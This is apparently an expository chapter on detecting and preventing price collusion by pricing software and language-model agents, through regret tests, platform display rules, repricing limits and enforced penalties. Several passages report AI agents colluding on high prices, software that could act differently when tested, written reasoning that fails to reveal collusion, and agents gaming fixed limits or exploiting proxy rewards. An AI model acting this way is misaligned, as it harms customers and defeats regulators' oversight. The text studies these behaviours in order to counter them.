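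The UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements doesn't cover *tacit coordination*, in which firms keep prices high by watching and anticipating one another. However, the CMA can open a market investigation without any evidence of wrongdoing and then impose remedies as drastic as ordering a firm to sell part of its business. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. These powers are the most direct existing way to deal with independent programs that have learned to charge high prices. An authority would still need to find out whether software caused a market's high prices.

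### Prohibiting the strategy

In 2018, Harrington proposed a more direct solution, which was to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not the firms had communicated. Courts look for communication when people set prices because nobody can observe the strategy in a manager's head. But a pricing program contains its strategy, so investigators can read the code, or feed the program different market conditions and record the prices it chooses.

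To identify these properties, researchers would first let learning programs compete in simulated markets, where some would settle on high prices and others on competitive ones. They would then look for features common in the programs that charged high prices and rare in the rest. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those features forbidden, to check whether prices fell and whether the programs could still respond to changes in costs and demand.

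Retaliation is the obvious behavior to prohibit, but a price cut meant as punishment can look just like one made to win back customers, and banning both would outlaw ordinary competition. A rule could instead prohibit only price cuts that lose money in the short run, though it would still miss programs that keep prices high without retaliatory price cuts.

The main objection to the proposal is that it punishes independent profit-seeking. An owner who buys a program and tells it to maximize profit is doing what any ambitious shopkeeper would do, and she may have no idea what it has learned. Her neighbour could lawfully keep his price at 3 euros by watching hers through the window, so it seems unfair to fine her because a program did the watching.

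A prohibition on specific properties at least answers Turner's objection about remedies, since a firm can follow the order "do not use software that does this". Suppliers could test their products before selling them, and an authority could begin by ordering changes instead of imposing fines. Treating software more strictly than people also makes sense if software keeps prices high much more often than people do. Werner's experiment supports this for markets with two firms, but not for markets with three once people have some practice. But researchers still disagree about what the best-studied programs have learned, so they cannot give a legislature a reliable list of properties to prohibit.

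### A test based on regret

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a test in 2024 that doesn't require understanding the pricing program. The test checks whether a seller could have earned noticeably more by replacing the prices it charged with others, given what its competitors were charging at the time. The extra amount it could have earned is a form of swap regret, which they call *calibrated regret*. A competitive seller should have very little, because it would have taken any easy opportunity to undercut.

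The seller must record the prices it posted, the amounts it sold and the probability with which its program chose each price. In the original version of the test, the program must also occasionally try each available price at random. These trials let the auditor estimate what the other prices would have earned. If a program tries a price on one day in a hundred, each of those days counts as a hundred days in the calculation.

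Suppose kiosk A's program charges 3 euros on 990 days and 2 euros on 10 randomly chosen days, while B always charges 3. In its records, A sold 40 cups a day at 3 euros and 90 at 2. At a cost of 1 euro a cup, its daily profit was 80 euros at the higher price and 90 at the lower. Charging 2 on the 990 days when it charged 3 would have earned A another 9,900 euros, so its regret averages 9.90 euros a day. If both kiosks had normally charged 2 and A had tried 3 on the 10 random days, its regret would have been only 0.30 euros a day, which is the cost of the trials. An auditor who allowed regret of up to 1 euro a day would fail the first program and pass the second.

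The calculation takes B's prices as given, so A can't justify its high price by saying that B would have retaliated. A also can't excuse the price by saying that its program never learned that undercutting would pay. The test therefore covers both genuine and spurious collusion without telling them apart, which is its greatest advantage over a ban on retaliation. It would also catch the seller in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* who priced at random, because that seller could have earned more than three times as much by always undercutting its learning rival. The learning rival would pass the test, so an authority needs to audit every seller in a market.

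Swap regret matters because ordinary external regret can be zero at high prices, as it was for the two sellers who charged 4, 4 and 10 euros. In a 2025 follow-up, Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang showed that a competitor can manipulate programs that guarantee only low external regret into charging high prices. They also dropped the requirement to try every price. Instead, the auditor calculates the highest regret consistent with the available records, so sparse records make it harder for a seller to pass.

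The test's main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Hartline, Long and Zhang address this by passing a seller if its regret would be low at some plausible cost. If a cup of coffee cost kiosk A 1.20 euros instead of 1, the kiosk would earn 72 euros a day at either price and have no reason to undercut B. A can therefore pass by overstating its cost by 20 cents. The 2025 paper acknowledges this loophole and suggests limiting the auditor to costs that are reasonable for the industry. That would help with coffee, but less with products whose costs vary a lot between firms.

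Innocent sellers can also fail the test. A program that is still experimenting has high regret, and so does one that is bad at setting prices. A seller who accepts less profit now to build a loyal clientele also looks inefficient, because the records contain only her current sales. In effect, the test requires pricing software to be good at setting prices as well as competitive. It also needs many observations. A thousand price changes take almost three years at one a day, but only about a week at one every ten minutes.

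### Experiments on the software

An authority with access to the programs could also repeat the researchers' forced price changes, ideally in a simulation so that no customers are affected. Suppose it forces one firm's program to cut its price. If the rival then cuts its own price by more than its immediate profit would justify, and the forced cut is unprofitable, this suggests a threat to punish price cuts. The authority should test both firms and force price rises as well as cuts, because the dispute over the Q-learning programs showed that the response to a single cut can be misleading.

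Even a careful version of the test can miss profitable ways of undercutting that take several steps, and high prices that don't depend on threats. A supplier who knew what the test looked like could also design software to behave differently during it, as Wilke's self-copying programs evolved to do.

Pairing a program with rivals it has not competed against before shows whether its high prices depend on a particular partner, as those of the Q-learning programs largely did. If prices fall, the test does not show whether the old pair had learned to punish. If prices stay high, the program may still be a problem, because one that always follows its competitor's price upwards would keep prices high with many different partners. The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached prices near the monopoly level despite starting with no shared history, so an auditor would learn little about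 language models from this test.

An auditor can also examine a language model's explanations of what it is doing. But Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that a model's written reasoning is not sufficient evidence of whether it is colluding.

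## Market rules that withstand learning agents

An auditor can find high prices only after customers have started paying them, but the operator of an auction or online marketplace can try to prevent them by choosing rules that make them unprofitable. Economists have studied such rules for decades, and one of the strongest properties they look for is *strategy-proofness*. A rule is strategy-proof if each player does best by acting honestly, whatever the others do.

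The second-price auction is the standard example. A bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to her, so she doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, and the designer doesn't need to know what the bidders believe about one another.

### Where honest play breaks down

A learning program has to discover honest play from its results, which may not clearly distinguish honest bids from dishonest ones. In a second-price auction for a painting worth 10 euros to the bidder, bids of 8, 10 and 15 all earn 3 euros when the highest rival bid is 7. The program can learn that 10 is better only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 15. If that seldom happens before it stops exploring, it may settle on a dishonest bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders reached the equilibrium in second-price auctions, but tended to stay below it when the researchers pushed them towards lower bids.

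Strategy-proofness also covers only one auction at a time. Suppose two bidders meet every day, and each day's item is worth 10 euros to both. If both bid honestly, the winner pays 10 and neither makes a profit. If they take turns bidding 10 and 0, each makes 10 euros every second day. They don't need threats to sustain this arrangement, because the bidder whose turn it is to bid 0 would have to pay 10 euros to win, and so would gain nothing by bidding more.

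A seller who changes the terms from day to day can also exploit a learner. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer whose program is mean-based, meaning that it rarely chooses a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. In one of the paper's examples, with amounts converted to euros, a seller offers one item a day for 1,200 days. The item is worth 1 euro to the buyer on half of the days, 2 euros on a quarter and 4 euros on the other quarter, in random order. The best fixed price would earn the seller an average of 1 euro a day, or 1,200 euros in total.

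Instead, the seller lets the program bid either 4 euros or nothing. For the first 600 days, a bid of 4 gets the item free. After that, it costs the full 4 euros. The program keeps a separate record for each value:

| Value to the buyer | Result of bidding 4, days 1–600 | Result of bidding 4, days 601–1,200 | When the program stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | Gains 1 each time | Loses 3 each time | About day 800 |
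| 2 euros | Gains 2 each time | Loses 2 each time | Only at the end |
| 4 euros | Gains 4 each time | Breaks even | Never |

The program pays 4 euros every day from day 601 to day 800, and on about half of the days after that. The seller earns 1,600 euros because the early gifts keep the program's record for bidding 4 positive long after 4 has become a bad bid.

The seller can improve this auction by offering more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues' main result is that such an auction can collect almost the item's full value from any mean-based program, or about 2 euros a day in the example. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs. The program's owner keeps almost nothing, even though the program has almost no external regret, since no single bid would have done noticeably better. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg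 and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several buyers.

Braverman and colleagues call their auction unnatural because it works by getting the program to bid more than the item is worth. Even if the program never overbids, the seller can earn 1,400 euros in the example by running a first-price auction and lowering the minimum price after 400 days. The buyer can protect herself with a program that also checks whether it would have done better by acting as if the item were worth less to her. On the 2-euro days, this check would show that the program would have done better by stopping when it did on the 1-euro days. Against such a program, the seller can't do meaningfully better than by charging the best fixed price.

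A market designer could protect buyers by requiring the seller to publish its rules and keep to them. Braverman and colleagues note that search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum ad prices, and that anecdotal evidence suggests these prices change over time. They also cite a study finding that most bidding on Bing was consistent with no-regret learning. Neither observation shows that a search engine has exploited its advertisers this way, but a search engine would have the opportunity and a motive to do so.

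### Showing customers the cheaper seller

A marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding by deciding which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) begins with a rule that shows only the cheapest few sellers. If sellers don't collude, they compete so hard for a place that prices fall to cost. Customers lose some variety, but in the model they are still better off if the platform shows more than about 37 per cent of the products.

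Patient sellers can still collude under this rule. If the platform shows only one of two sellers and both charge the same high price, each gets the customers half the time. A seller that undercuts gets all of them once, then earns nothing if its rival responds with a price war. The threat of a price war deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Without the rule, the threshold in the original Q-learning market was 0.39, so the rule makes collusion slightly harder, but the programs in that market had a discount factor of 0.95, well above both thresholds. When sellers collude fully, the rule makes customers worse off, because the price falls too little to make up for the lost variety.

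Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of Q-learning programs, in the original market and in one with more similar products. They measured *consumer surplus*, which is what the purchases are worth to customers minus what they pay:

| | Original market | More similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Average price without the rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Change in price when all customers see one seller | −7% | −8% |
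| Change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Learning settings in which customers gained | 13% | 83% |

The last row covers 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration when the platform applies the rule to 70 per cent of customers. The rule could therefore do harm if the platform used it for books, but good if it used it for batteries.

Their second rule also rewards past price cuts. The cheapest seller wins the place and keeps it in the next period, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This protects a price-cutting seller from retaliation. Suppose an app shows only one of the two kiosks, a cup of coffee costs 1 euro to make, and 100 customers a day will pay up to 3 euros. If both kiosks charge 3 euros and the app chooses between them at random, each earns an average profit of 100 euros a day.

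Now suppose the margin is 2 euros. Kiosk A makes 190 euros in one day by charging 2.90, then lowers its price to 2. Kiosk B would have to charge less than zero to win the place back, so A can go on making 100 euros a day indefinitely. Kiosk B could do the same, so an agreement would keep both from cutting only if each earned more than 100 euros a day, but there are only 200 euros to share. Johnson and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, prices fall to cost however patient the sellers are.

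The programs also responded strongly in simulations, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75 per cent. The published version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), attributes this to the rule preventing the programs from taking turns serving the customers and splitting the profit.

These rules reduce variety and favor some sellers over others that may be equally good. A very large advantage could also keep out a new seller with lower costs. Platforms do not always want lower prices, either. A platform's profit can rise or fall under these rules, depending on how it charges sellers, so some platforms would adopt them voluntarily and others would resist.

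### Limits on repricing

A regulator could instead restrict the speed that gives some sellers power over others. It might require all sellers to change their prices at the same time, say at six each morning. In the earlier example of two shops, the fast shop could no longer wait for the slow one to choose and then undercut it, so prices would fall from 3.43 and 3.14 euros to 3 euros each. The rule would also stop the fast shop from forcing prices up to 6 euros by instantly matching its rival. The regulator would only need to check when prices changed, but sellers couldn't adjust their prices during a midday surge in demand.

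This rule wouldn't prevent every kind of high price. The original Q-learning programs set their prices simultaneously and still reached about 1.78. A daily limit would slow them down, since 850,000 periods would take more than 2,300 years. Language model agents would be a bigger problem. Fish and colleagues' experiment lasted 300 periods, less than a year of daily prices.

Another option is to let sellers reprice whenever they like but forbid their software from using rivals' prices. A program could still respond to demand, costs and the season, but it could no longer match a price cut automatically. This rule would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to inspect each program, and a seller could infer a rival's price cut from a sudden drop in her own sales. It would also not stop programs like those of Eschenbaum and colleagues, which kept prices high when they could see only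 their own last price.

The case for both limits comes mainly from Brown and MacKay's model and their data on five retailers. It is strong when one seller is much faster than the others, but weak when equally fast programs have learned to price high together.

### Choosing what the agents observe

Learning agents can compete harder when they have better information, as Q-learning bidders did when they learned what bid would have won. They can also use information to coordinate, as language model agents did with their rivals' price histories. This suggests that a marketplace should tell sellers what they could have earned and hide what their rivals did, but sellers can often infer their rivals' actions from the first figure. If the platform tells kiosk A that a price of 2 euros would have earned it 90 euros yesterday, A can work out that B charged 3, because the figure would have been 50 if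 B had charged 2.

A monthly average would hide more. Seller A could still learn from it that undercutting pays, but couldn't tell on which day B had cut its price, and any retaliation would come late. Late retaliation might still deter a very patient seller, and a seller whose costs had just changed would have to wait for useful feedback. Customers also need to see current prices, and rival sellers can look at the same public website. The approach therefore suits sealed-bid auctions better than shops.

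A platform sometimes does better by keeping sellers uninformed about its own rules. Gur, Macnamara and colleagues (2019) study a platform that can promote a product and wants to maximize consumer surplus. A seller can learn the value of the promotion from her sales and adjust her price, so they design promotion policies that prevent her from learning it. This is the opposite of the remedy for auctions, so a designer needs to know what the information would let an agent calculate.

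### Written bans and enforced penalties

A rule can also punish the outcome without changing the market. *Institutional AI* compares a written ban with enforced penalties in a market where two language model agents choose how much of two products to make. Each agent can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. In the first version, the agents had no rules about competition. In the second, their prompts prohibited colluding, dividing up the market, and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them.

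In the third, the researchers used a *governance graph*, a public list of the statuses a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. A firm starts in good standing and can then receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension, but it can return to good standing from any stage. A simple program checks for signs of coordination, such as each firm specialising in one product, and applies the penalties automatically. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 100 per cent. In every round, the agents receive a notice of their own status and their rival's.

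The design follows the standard economics of deterrence. A penalty deters collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from it and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns each kiosk an extra 30 euros a day and the authority catches it one day in ten, the penalty must cost at least 300 euros.

The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models alone and in pairs:

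| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe signs of collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe signs | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference on average, and two GPT-5 mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced the signs of collusion in all six combinations of models. This was partly due to actual punishment rather than just the threat of it, since 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning, fine or suspension.

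The result is less clear than the table suggests. The program fined agents for concentration and specialisation, which were also the signs used to measure collusion, so it isn't surprising that both fell. The collusion scale also leaves out prices. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one builds on, firms often made about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. Under that experiment's demand formula, such a split gives a price of 57.50 dollars, compared with 63.33 in the one-shot equilibrium. Customers would have paid less in a market that scores high for collusion than in a competitive one.

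The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which is more specific than anything in the written ban, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. A fourth version, with the notices but no fines, would have helped separate them.

Garra avoids this problem by hiding the penalty. His agents saw only their profit after a deduction for expected damages, and their notes contained no clear evidence that they had noticed a regulator. With the profit prompt, the average price was 57 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level without any rule, 24 per cent with a warning in the prompt and 8 per cent with the hidden deduction. By the end, the deduction took only about 5 per cent of the firms' profits. Garra ran each condition seven times with one model and calls the results exploratory, but he measured prices directly. Both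 experiments suggest that a penalty works better than a warning, and Garra's gives better evidence that customers benefit.

### Attacking a rule in simulation

A designer can look for loopholes in a rule before introducing it by writing it as code and training agents to maximise their profit under it in a simulated market. Once the agents' behaviour settles, she checks whether they have profited in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. If they have, she changes the rule and trains them again. The simulated workers in "The AI Economist" found such a loophole when they learned to alternate between high and low incomes to lower their tax.

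A designer's choice of what to measure matters as much as how well the agents attack. In *Institutional AI*, one condition for a firm to return to good standing is market concentration below a fixed limit. Two firms could split each product 77 to 23 and still meet that condition, although the split in the one-shot equilibrium is about 64 to 36. A designer who tracked only the firms' compliance would miss this. Tracking prices would at least show whether it hurt customers. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed limits, and recommend testing for this.

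The researchers tried a small set of candidate penalties, tested the best ones on a second family of models, and fixed the rules before collecting the results in the table. This reduces the risk of choosing penalties that worked only by luck. The test was not an attack on the rules, though, because the agents were trying to earn a profit over a single run and could not practise against the final rules.

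A second learning program can also design the rules. It tries a rule for displaying sellers, lets simulated Q-learning sellers adapt, receives the resulting consumer surplus as its reward, then tries another rule. The rules it finds can work better than simple ones worked out on paper, which may be fragile when sellers behave unexpectedly. But this program is also a learning agent rewarded on a proxy, and it can exploit flaws in the simulated customers.

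If an attack succeeds, the designer can examine the trick and judge whether it would work in a real market, but a failed attack shows only that these agents didn't find a loophole in the time they had. The simple display rule helped customers under some learning settings but not others, so a designer who had tested only one setting could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Different software may also find different tricks, as the agents that first fooled the NetHack benchmark did.

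Real sellers can also do things that the simulation leaves out. On many marketplaces, they bid for advertising as well as set prices. Theory and some data from Amazon suggest that when searching takes customers a lot of effort, learning programs may coordinate on low advertising bids, which reduces sellers' costs and can bring prices below the competitive level. A platform that had simulated only prices might harm its customers by introducing a rule to break up this coordination.

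### When revision can stop

Every correction gives the agents a new rule to learn. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the researchers fenced in the playground, and the agents then learned to surf on boxes. A designer who keeps revising a market rule may eventually reach one she no longer needs to change, but this depends partly on how she revises it.

Suppose an authority fines any kiosk that charges more than 10 per cent above its estimate of the competitive price, which starts at 2 euros. Both kiosks charge 2.20, the most they can without a fine. If the authority uses last year's average price as its new estimate, the kiosks can charge 2.42 the next year and 2.66 the year after. The limit keeps rising until they no longer want to charge more. If the authority instead averages last year's price with its original estimate, the price settles at about 2.44. If it bases the estimate only on what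 coffee costs to make, the price stays at 2.20.

As with the bank that kept refitting its lending rule, the rule settles if each revision leads to a smaller one. But the kiosks that settle at 2.44 are still overcharging. The authority does best when it relies on a measure the kiosks can't influence.

If the authority revises the rule before the programs have adapted to the last version, it is responding to behaviour that will soon change anyway. Language model agents might adapt in days, while Q-learning programs could take years. If the authority doesn't know which software the sellers use, it can't easily tell whether a month without visible problems means the rule has worked or the programs are still learning.

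Even a well-timed revision is unlikely to be the last if firms can still profit from breaking the spirit of the rule. Under Johnson and colleagues' second display rule, a seller that learns better should find undercutting more profitable, so better software helps the designer. Fines for concentration, by contrast, still let any pair of firms earn the extra profit if they can coordinate just below the limit. Better software will make such pairs more common, so the designer will have to keep moving the limit.
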